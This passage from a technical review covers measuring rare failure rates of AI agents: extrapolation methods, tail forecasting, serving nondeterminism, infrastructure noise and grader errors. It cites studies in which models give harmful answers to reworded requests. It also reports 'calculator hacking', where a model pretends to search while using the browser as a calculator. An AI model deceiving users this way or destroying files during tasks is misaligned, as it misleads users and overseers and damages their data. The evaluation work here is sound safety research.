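ALE is also inaccurate when the anchor is too high. When it was one unit higher, only 6 of 35 estimates were within a factor of three. On another task, 698 of the 1,024 anchor outputs failed, and extrapolation would have overestimated the two models' rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE now gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, so this task is not among the 41. The researchers added that rule after obtaining the direct count for this task, so it still needs to be tested on new cases.

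Neither team tested an agent that uses tools, but long runs should be less of a problem for their methods than for importance sampling. Over 1,000 tokens, turning every even choice between two words into a 57-to-43 choice made importance sampling need about 20,000 times as many runs. If those choices are unrelated to the failure, they don't affect the failure counts taken at several mixing levels. They do add noise to ALE's scores, but for a shift of that size, one standard error is a factor of only about 1.6 with 100 failures.

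### From the worst tasks in a sample to the worst in deployment

Mixing models estimates the failure rate on one task. A company that expects a million different requests may want to know how dangerous the worst of them will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts this from a few hundred requests, even if none of them produced a failure.

They start with the per-task failure rate $p$ of each request, which they call its elicitation probability, and convert it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of requests that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail is close to a straight line:

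$$\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores and extends the line to $S=1/n$, which gives the score that about one request in $n$ will exceed. For the failure rate $p$, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides $-\ln p$ by the same factor.

Suppose that among 1,000 requests the highest failure rate is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. The logarithm of the second rate is 1.5 times that of the first. A line through these two points predicts a highest rate of about 0.2% among 10,000 requests, 1.7% among 100,000, and 6.5% among a million. The forecast is sensitive to the few highest failure rates. If the highest rate had been one in 1,000, the same calculation would predict 18% among 100,000 requests instead of 1.7%.

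Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and calculated the probability that Claude models would respond with one particular harmful sentence. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

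Later checks have had mixed results. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but the 70% set was little more than twice the size of the first, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

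In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user messages labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the highest failure probability among 2,050 messages was 1.8 orders of magnitude above the forecast made from 250 messages.

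They trace such errors to three sources. Random variation in the top ten scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A dangerous type of request that is too rare to appear in the sample but common enough to appear in deployment makes it too low. A tester can look for curvature by fitting the line to a small random part of the sample and checking it against the rest, but this check can't reveal a type of request that is missing from the whole sample.

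Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model until its highest scores follow the line, instead of changing the forecast. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. It also lowered the risk. However, only a developer can use this method, and a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

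For agents, the main difficulty is getting the scores. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence exactly, without sampling. An agent can lose ledger.db in many different ways, so each task's failure rate has to be estimated separately, and 100 runs per task can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. The forecast therefore needs another method, such as importance sampling, to estimate the scores.

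### From single steps to whole runs

Tasks also differ in length, and longer ones give an agent more chances to fail. If each step fails with probability $e$, independently of the others, a run of $T$ steps fails with probability

$$1-(1-e)^T.$$

If an agent makes one error in every 100,000 steps, a 1,000-step run fails about 1% of the time. By the same formula, if 1% of 1,000-step runs fail, a ten-step run should fail about once in 10,000 times.

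If the assumption holds, this saves less work than it seems to, because collecting 100 failures takes 10 million steps on average whether the runs are long or short. A tester saves work only by skipping steps that can't fail. If only the two delete commands in a 200-step ledger run can harm the file, sampling just those two steps takes about a hundredth of the work. But the tester must be sure that no other step can harm the file, and the overwriting runs would disprove that.

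*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) measured step errors in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each move came from a separate model call, which was given only the procedure, the previous move and the current position. The error rate was around one in 1,000 for responses of normal length and about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens. The error rate hardly changed with the number of disks, so testing steps on small puzzles could predict the rate on large ones.

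At one error in 1,000, a million steps would contain about a thousand errors. Meyerson and colleagues therefore sampled each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes. If the samples are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote goes wrong with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-e}{e}\right)^{3}},$$

or about one in a billion, which gives the whole puzzle a 99.9% chance of success. The system did solve it without an error. By the rule of three, that one run puts a 95% upper bound of about 3 in a million on the error rate after voting, so it can't confirm a rate of one in a billion.

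The votes also showed that the samples were not fully independent. If every step had the same error rate, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole puzzle. Without strict limits on length and format, this happened far more often. One step took 18 votes to settle. Differences in error rate between steps barely affect the formula for runs without voting, which depends only on the average, but they matter a great deal for voting because the correct answer will usually lose the vote on a step that usually goes wrong.

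### When one error leads to another

The puzzle suited the formula unusually well because every call started from a correct position with a clean history. An ordinary agent reads its own earlier actions, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that seeing its own past errors in context causes a model to make more, and that showing it only the most recent turns reduces the effect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before answering, as most current agents do.

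Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for the same pattern in tool use, with data from 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee called a tool off-path if it did not appear in most successful runs by other model families. After an off-path call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-path too, compared with a base rate of 18.1%. Successful and failed runs looked much alike in the first half and separated clearly only near the end. This suggests that deviations build up, although part of the pattern may occur simply because an unusual subtask can require several calls to the same unusual tool.

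How much this matters depends on the definition of failure. If any error counts as a failure, errors after the first don't change whether a run fails, but they do raise the average error rate. Suppose 1% of 1,000-step runs fail, with ten errors each. The average is then one error in 10,000 steps, and the formula predicts that 9.5% of runs will fail.

Slips that are harmless in themselves but make a serious failure more likely cause the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too low. Suppose an agent destroys the file on one in a million steps when its history is clean, but on one in 10,000 steps after a slip. If a tenth of the steps in real runs follow a slip, the true failure rate over 1,000 steps is about 1.1%. Testing only steps with clean histories would give an estimate of 0.1%.

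Failure rates also depend on how often an agent recovers from its slips. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that slips on 3% of steps and, after a slip, has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the slip, about 60% survive.

Data on whole tasks don't settle whether the risk per step is constant. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a person would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how later fits, and Ord's own later analysis, pointed to a risk that falls as a task goes on. These fits use the curve

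$$P(\text{success})=e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length and $s$ sets the time scale. A value of $\kappa=1$ means constant risk, and estimates for leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9.

The difference grows when a tester extrapolates from long tasks, where failures are common, to short ones. If an agent completes half of 100-minute tasks, constant risk implies it fails 0.7% of one-minute tasks. With $\kappa=0.9$ the figure is 1.1%, and with $\kappa=0.6$ it is 4.3%.

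The risk of failure may appear to fall as tasks go on even if it is constant within each task. If half of the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time, the average is 50%. Doubling every task's length at constant risk lowers the average to 41%, because the easier tasks still succeed 81% of the time. If every task had started at 50%, the average would have dropped to 25%. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that results from tasks of different lengths can't distinguish this effect from a real fall in risk.

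*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite trend within runs, with accuracy per step dropping from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. But that average includes steps taken after an agent had already made an error, so it doesn't show that an agent with no earlier errors becomes more error-prone. To find out, a tester would have to compare early and late steps in runs with no errors so far, and compare steps at the same position with and without an earlier error. If either comparison shows a difference, a single per-step error rate can't predict how often the whole run fails.

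## What else a measured rate contains: serving noise, infrastructure and grader errors

All the methods so far assume that the agent's own sampling is the only source of randomness after a reset, and that every run the grader marks as a failure is one. Both assumptions are approximations, and the errors they introduce matter little when an agent fails in a tenth of its runs. But if the ledger agent fails once in 100,000 runs and a grading mistake affects one run in 1,000, the mistakes outnumber the failures by a hundred to one.

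### Why temperature 0 still varies

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports asking the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. An event with a rate of 0.8% can therefore arise without any deliberate randomness.

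The variation starts with rounding. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. For example, working from left to right, 0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup> + 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU (the processor that does the arithmetic) divides up its sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four numbers. For a single request, the GPU may split them between two units and calculate (a+b)+(c+d). With four requests, each unit adds all four numbers for one request in order, ((a+b)+c)+d. The results can differ in their last digits. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can determine which one is chosen, and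 the rest of the text depends on that choice.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. With BF16, a compact number format common in language models, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With FP32, a format that keeps more digits, the standard deviation was zero. In one example, the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which reversed their order.

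Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to how the GPU schedules parallel work. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical results. It argues that the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the batch varies. The 12 set-ups also fit this view, since each changed how the GPUs divided the work. The difference matters in practice because a tester who controls the server can repeat the batch, while a customer of a hosted model can't.

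Agents show the same effect. Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes at temperature 0 with each of two agents. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym scored from 19.8% to 25.2%, and DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent scored from 18.2% to 21.4%. Some of this spread may come from timing in the environment. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent to 20.4%, from 31.4% at its recommended temperature, although Devstral-2 stayed at about 64%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to remove random variation may therefore still see some, and may also measure a different success rate from the one the agent has at the temperature people use.

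Serving noise matters less when the model samples at its usual temperature, though Yuan and colleagues argue that it still adds variance. With 16 answers per AIME problem at temperature 0.7, one model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups. But ordinary sampling could explain most of that. If the within-task variance is 0.1, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points for 480 answers, and the standard deviation with FP32 was still 1.2 points.

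Serving noise changes the meaning of $p$ to the failure rate of the model as served, averaged over the server loads during the test. It doesn't make a count of independent runs less precise, because for a given number of runs the variance depends only on $p$, whatever the source of the randomness.

### What deterministic serving achieves and costs

Developers can stop other requests from affecting an answer by making the GPU add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With such routines, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical. Fixing the order often slows the computation, because the fastest order depends on the batch size.

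Estimates of how much determinism slows a server differ widely. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74%. A single request that needs determinism can also slow down everyone else's. In *LLM-42* (2026), one such request cut the throughput of a batch of 11 by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system built for determinism, reports an added delay of 1.8%.

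Zhao and colleagues' alternative processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size, so the GPU can keep using its fast routines. It handled 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order approach.

A model server's "deterministic" mode may still give different results for the same input. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They compared the models' raw token scores bit by bit while varying batch size, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. Three of the four configurations matched every time for Llama 3.1 8B, but all four had mismatches in every category for Gemma 3 4B. Their own system, which they verified with machine-checked proofs, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Results can also change with the hardware, and vLLM's *Reproducibility*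 promises identical output only on the same hardware and software version.

Determinism helps testers investigate a failure after it has occurred. If each run has its own recorded seed and the environment is deterministic too, the tester can replay the one run in 100,000 that deleted ledger.db, with extra logging, and find out what led to the deletion. Determinism does not lower the failure rate or the number of runs needed to measure it.

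Deterministic serving also makes importance weights more accurate. Testers calculate these weights from the probability of each token, which they often recompute in a second pass with different software. In Thinking Machines Lab's training experiments, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and recomputed probabilities was around 0.001 with ordinary serving and zero with deterministic serving. If that figure is an average per token, the divergence over a 1,000-token run is about 1, and a typical run's calculated weight is wrong by a factor of about four.

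### Repeats that are copies

Removing too much randomness can turn repeated runs into copies of one run. In vLLM, the seed is 0 by default, so separate launches give consistent results even above temperature 0. A tester who restarts the server before each run to get a clean reset may therefore draw the same random numbers every time.

Batching noise can hide the reuse of a seed across runs. Because of rounding, two runs with the same seed may diverge after a few hundred tokens, so a search for identical transcripts can miss them even though they are far from independent. The point where runs diverge is more informative, because ordinary sampling often separates them within the first few tokens. If runs at the usual temperature share much longer openings, the tester should check the seeds.

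Stored answers cause the same problem. Inspect, a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can save model outputs and reuse them for identical requests. UK AISI's *Caching* explains that the program normally includes the repeat number when it compares requests, so one repeat within a test doesn't receive another's saved output. Setting `per_epoch=False` turns this protection off. Even with it on, a tester who reruns the same 1,000 repeats within a week, the default storage time, can get the saved outputs back and mistakenly count 2,000 separate runs.

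Turning off stored answers and using each run's number as its seed fixes both problems. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, different seeds then give different answers, and each answer is reproducible. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) checked for copies before counting failures and found 100 unique samples for every combination of prompt and temperature.

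### What a reset leaves out

A reset restores the files but not the conditions on the machine. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended memory, and the loosest had no cap. From the strictest to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

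Raising resources to three times the recommended level cut errors to 2.1% but hardly changed success, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the extra resources raised success by letting the agent use approaches that had been impossible before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the machine runs out of memory before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

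The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Gian Segato, who wrote the study, later devised the method for setting resource limits in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Even the lowest error rate in this study, 0.5%, would leave about 150 of 30,000 runs without a verdict. Counting those as failures, to be safe, would raise the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 175. Resource limits could also change how often the agent fails. An agent that runs out of disk space might start deleting files to make room, which would never happen on a test machine with a large empty disk.

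Time limits and network speed are also part of the environment, since a slow response can make an agent with a deadline fail. Anthropic's researchers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure the effect.

A task may also change between runs if it uses a live web page or downloads the latest version of a package. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, the largest gains came from tasks where earlier failures were due to such drift, mismatched resources or faulty instructions. Some tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable. Leaving out troublesome tasks also changes the result. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble, so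 their scores exclude the other 23.

In benchmarks like τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer can make mistakes too. If it gives the wrong order number and the agent cancels that order, the grader may record a failure by the agent. A tester can read the failed conversations to count how many began this way, and repeat the test with a different customer model to see how much the choice of model matters.

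The agent's model can change without notice if someone else hosts it. UK AISI warns that a name such as "gpt-5.5" may point to a different version over time and recommends names that include a date. If the provider replaces the model after the first 20,000 of 30,000 runs without a failure, only the last 10,000 runs used the current model, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.

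### Runs that fail together

Testers usually run agents in batches (distinct from a model server's batches of requests), for example 100 runs at a time on one machine. Runs in a batch share the machine's load, its faults and the time of day, so they may not be independent. As with repeated runs of one task, the correction is to divide the number of runs by $1+(b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is now the batch size and $\rho$ the correlation between runs in a batch. With batches of 100 and a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 runs give as much information as 10,000/1.99, or about 5,000, independent ones.

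When failures are rare, even a correlation of 0.01 between runs in the same batch is strong. Suppose that one batch in 1,000 runs on a faulty machine, where each run has a 1% chance of losing ledger.db, and that the agent never fails on other machines. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000, and the correlation is 0.01. After one failure, every other run in that batch has a 1% chance of failing, which is a thousand times the overall rate.

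The formula describes the precision of an estimated rate. When no failures are observed, the increase in the upper bound depends on how failures cluster. In this example, a batch on the faulty machine has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, so 10,000 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 4.7 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for independent runs.

Smaller batches reduce the loss of information. With ten runs per batch, the same 10,000 runs would be as informative as about 9,200 independent ones. Anthropic recommends running tests at several times and on several days, which averages out some of the shared conditions. The correlation is hard to estimate, because a test with two or three failures can't show whether failures cluster. A tester can measure the correlation for a common outcome, such as whether the agent finishes the task, but must then assume that the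 rare failure clusters to a similar degree.

### When the grader is wrong

Let $s$ be the grader's *sensitivity*, the share of real failures it flags, and $f$ its *false-alarm rate*, the share of failure-free runs it flags. The share of all runs that it flags is then

$$q=p\,s+(1-p)\,f.$$

Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. In 100,000 runs, the grader would flag about nine of the ten expected failures and about 100 of the other runs. About 92% of the flags would be false, and the observed rate would be about 11 times the true one.

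A grader that is right 99.9% of the time can still greatly overestimate a rare failure rate. If the true rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, about half of the detections are false. Missed cases can lower an estimate by at most 100%, but false alarms can inflate it by any factor if the true rate is low enough. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where the team estimates how often users see forbidden content. The team writes its grader's instructions to keep false alarms as low as possible while still catching enough real cases.

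Graders that are programs also make mistakes. The ledger grader would raise a false alarm if the project's tests rewrote ledger.db with the same records in a different order. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others check too little and accept incomplete solutions. Such errors recur across runs of the same task, so repeating the task doesn't average them out.

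### Correcting the count

If the tester knows $s$ and $f$, solving the equation for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat q-f}{s-f}.$$

In the example, 109 flags in 100,000 runs give (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, people have to check some runs by hand to estimate both error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from this step. With $m_0$ checked runs that contain no failure and $m_1$ that do, the variance is approximately

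$$\frac{1}{(\hat s-\hat f)^2}\left[\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+(1-\hat p)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{m_0}+\hat p^2\,\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{m_1}\right].$$

When failures are rare, the middle term is the main source of error. If people have checked 10,000 failure-free runs, the standard error of the corrected rate is 3.7 in 10,000, nearly four times the rate. Reducing the standard error to half the rate would take about a million graded runs and a million more that people have checked. With a perfect grader, 40,000 runs would be enough.

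Calibration sets of ordinary size are too small to correct rates this low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether two reviewers had made the same point. The model was right on 61 of 70 pairs that matched and 91 of 94 that didn't, so its estimated false-alarm rate is 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. That is good enough to correct a rate of 30%, but if the observed rate is below 3.2%, the corrected rate is negative.

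The same weakness affects a test of whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit $\alpha$ on the true rate into a limit of $f+(s-f)\alpha$ on the observed rate. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the true rate, the rate observed with our grader would have to be below 1.09 per 1,000. An agent that never fails would have an observed rate of 1.00 per 1,000, so a small error in $f$ could change the result.

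If one agent's writing style triggers more false alarms from the grader, that agent will look worse than another that is equally safe. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), using the same calibration for different models is risky for this reason.

### Reading the flagged runs

A better use of people's time is to read the 109 flagged runs. If the readers make no mistakes, they confirm nine failures and discard the rest. The confirmed rate is 9 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 33%, compared with about 370% for the correction based on 10,000 checked runs.

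Reviewing the flagged runs removes false alarms but not misses, because nobody reads the runs that the grader passed. The confirmed rate therefore estimates $s\,p$, which is lower than $p$. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) presents its rate of 10.91% as a minimum because its grader raised few false alarms but missed many cases.

For a clean record, the 95% upper bound becomes

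$$p_U\approx\frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

If 30,000 runs produce no confirmed failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.1 in 10,000 when the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 and 5 in 10,000 when it is 0.2. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, a model grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. Without independent checks by people, a flag rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true failure rate.

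The grader's misses are too rare to find by reading a random sample of the unflagged runs. In the example, the grader misses one failure in every 100,000 runs. If people read 3,000 unflagged runs and find nothing, up to one in 1,000 could still contain a failure, which is ten times the total failure rate.

A method from Dobi and colleagues could make this search more efficient. They pick items for checking with a probability that rises with a risk score, then weight each item by the inverse of that probability. In the ledger task, people would read more of the runs with broad delete commands. As with importance sampling, though, a failure with a low risk score will probably not appear in the sample.

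Testing the grader on known failures is easier. The tester can delete ledger.db at the end of 100 finished runs, or collect 100 failures from an altered model, and see how many the grader flags. If it flags 90, the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 82% to 95%, which is precise enough. But this is only its sensitivity to failures the tester thought of. A grader that caught every deletion might still miss an agent that changes one number in the file.

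### What has to match because nobody can measure it

Testers can measure how infrastructure affects common outcomes by counting them. Anthropic, for example, could detect a 6-percentage-point change in success rate with an ordinary benchmark. But showing that a memory limit doubles a failure rate of one in 200,000 would take millions of runs under each limit. For rare failures, testers therefore have to copy the conditions of real use, including the serving software, time limits and memory, and assume that any remaining differences don't matter.

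A tester who controls the model and the machines can make that assumption fairly safe by fixing the versions and logging every crash. An outside tester of a hosted model can record the dates of the runs and repeat a few fixed prompts to look for changes, but a change too small to show in the responses could still double the rate of a rare failure. Both testers have to assume how sensitive the grader is to unforeseen failures. They can best reduce their dependence on this assumption by having the grader check the final state as completely as possible, for example by comparing every record in ledger.db instead of searching the transcript for delete commands.

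## From fixed tasks to varied inputs and real use

Even if a tester has matched all these conditions and knows exactly how often the agent deletes ledger.db in the ledger task, that rate may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real use. Users will give it other folders, files and instructions.

A simple calculation shows how poor. Suppose the agent fails 5% of the time in one of every 1,000 situations that users bring, and never fails in the rest. The average failure rate is 0.001 × 5%, or 5 in 100,000. A tester who picks one situation will almost certainly pick a harmless one, and 30,000 runs of it will show no failures. The resulting upper bound of one in 10,000 applies only to that task. If the tester instead runs the agent once in each of 30,000 randomly chosen situations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

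$$1-(1-0.00005)^{30{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-1.5}\approx 78\%.$$

Tests on a fixed set of prompts can also overestimate failures in real use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* multiplies the average failure rate on 90 prompts by the number of queries a deployed model receives to forecast the expected number of incidents. This works if users' queries resemble the 90 prompts. If only one query in 1,000 resembles them and the others never cause failures, the forecast is 1,000 times too high.

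### What repeated runs of one task are good for

The 30,000 varied runs produce 1.5 failures on average. So few failures can show that a problem exists, but they aren't enough to find the cause or to tell whether a new version of the agent is better.

Once the tester knows which situation is dangerous, repeated runs of it can do both. If a fix halves the failure rate there, from 5% to 2.5%, detecting the change with 80% power takes about 900 runs of each version. In randomly chosen situations, the same fix lowers the rate from 5 to 2.5 in 100,000, and detecting that takes about 940,000 runs of each version.

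A fixed task also lets the tester change one thing at a time. If the agent stops deleting ledger.db when the tester moves the file to another folder and changes nothing else, the file's location is part of the cause. Two failures in unrelated folders differ in too many ways to support that kind of conclusion.

Some evidence suggests that improvements on fixed tasks carry over to real use. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and turned the observed failures into tests. It found that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This finding supports using fixed tasks to see whether a failure is becoming rarer, but not to predict its rate.

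### How much the input matters

Researchers had already estimated the probability of rare failures across inputs for computer-vision models. In October 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took up the problem for language models, in work summarised in the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*. Their set-up was the reverse of the ledger task, because the models always chose the most likely token and all the randomness came from the input. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of random English words, and estimated how often a tiny model would output one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

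The most accurate methods sampled inputs that made the token more likely, then used importance weights to correct for this. Another method split the model's final internal state into two parts and combined parts from different inputs as if they were independent, so 65,000 inputs gave about four billion combinations. It was less accurate in this test, but it didn't need to find any input that produced the token, so it could help where no search finds a failing input. ARC acknowledges that single tokens are far from the behaviours people worry about, which probably involve long outputs or actions in the world.

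Kim and colleagues studied whole answers to school maths problems. They wrote nine templates and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Three small models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong. In some templates, one value caused most of the failures. When gpt-oss-20b had to count blue golf balls, 82% of its failures came from versions where 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a problem about making coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math's failures came from versions with a 1 in the ratio of sugar to water, because the 1 led it to convert cups into teaspoons needlessly. A test with one fixed version of either problem would give a failure rate far too high or far too low for the template as a whole.

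The researchers used the cross-entropy method to learn which values to draw more often, then corrected for the uneven sampling with importance weights. The tester chooses both input distributions, so these weights are easy to calculate, and the method works even on models whose token probabilities are hidden. It needed up to 156 times fewer samples than drawing all versions equally often, but that case was exceptional. With the largest number of votes per problem, the typical reduction was about fivefold.

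Voting also explains much of the saving. In the case with the 156-fold saving, a vote among 16 answers decided the result for each problem. With only four answers per problem, the saving almost disappeared. Voting among more answers filters out chance mistakes and leaves the problems that the model usually gets wrong, which are easier to target. An agent's actions, such as deleting a file, take effect without a vote, so the smaller savings are probably a better guide for testing agents.

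Wording can matter even more than numbers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer about once in a million times. For one rewording of that request, the estimate was 19%. If users were equally likely to use the original or any of its 25 rewordings, and the other 24 never produced a harmful answer, the average rate would be 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the original's rate.

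Picking the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the difference, and the lowest estimates may be too low because the altered model missed some kinds of harmful answer. Direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Nobody has shown that an agent's rare mistakes are equally sensitive to wording, but it would be unsafe to assume that "delete the temporary files" and "clean up this folder" carry the same risk to ledger.db.

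Any average over inputs therefore depends on which inputs it includes. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* shows this with RareTrap, a method that needs only a model's responses. To make each prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using a small open model's numerical representations of tokens. It then applies adaptive splitting, keeping the 10% of prompts with the most extreme responses at each stage.

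In one test, a response counted as a failure if it had at least 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, RareTrap went through three steps that each kept a tenth of the prompts, after which 33.5% of the last group produced responses that long. The estimated failure rate was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000, from 3,700 prompts. Four comparisons with direct sampling gave consistent results, but the researchers don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

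Some rates varied widely with the source of the prompts. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B reached the limit on 55% of prompts built from its own token representations, but on 0.9% of prompts built from those of a small Qwen model. The researchers therefore present their rates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### Replaying real conversations

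Users' conversations with the previous model are a better source of inputs for developers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next response. A grader model checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

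In the main test, the researchers used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, then compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error factor |
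|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
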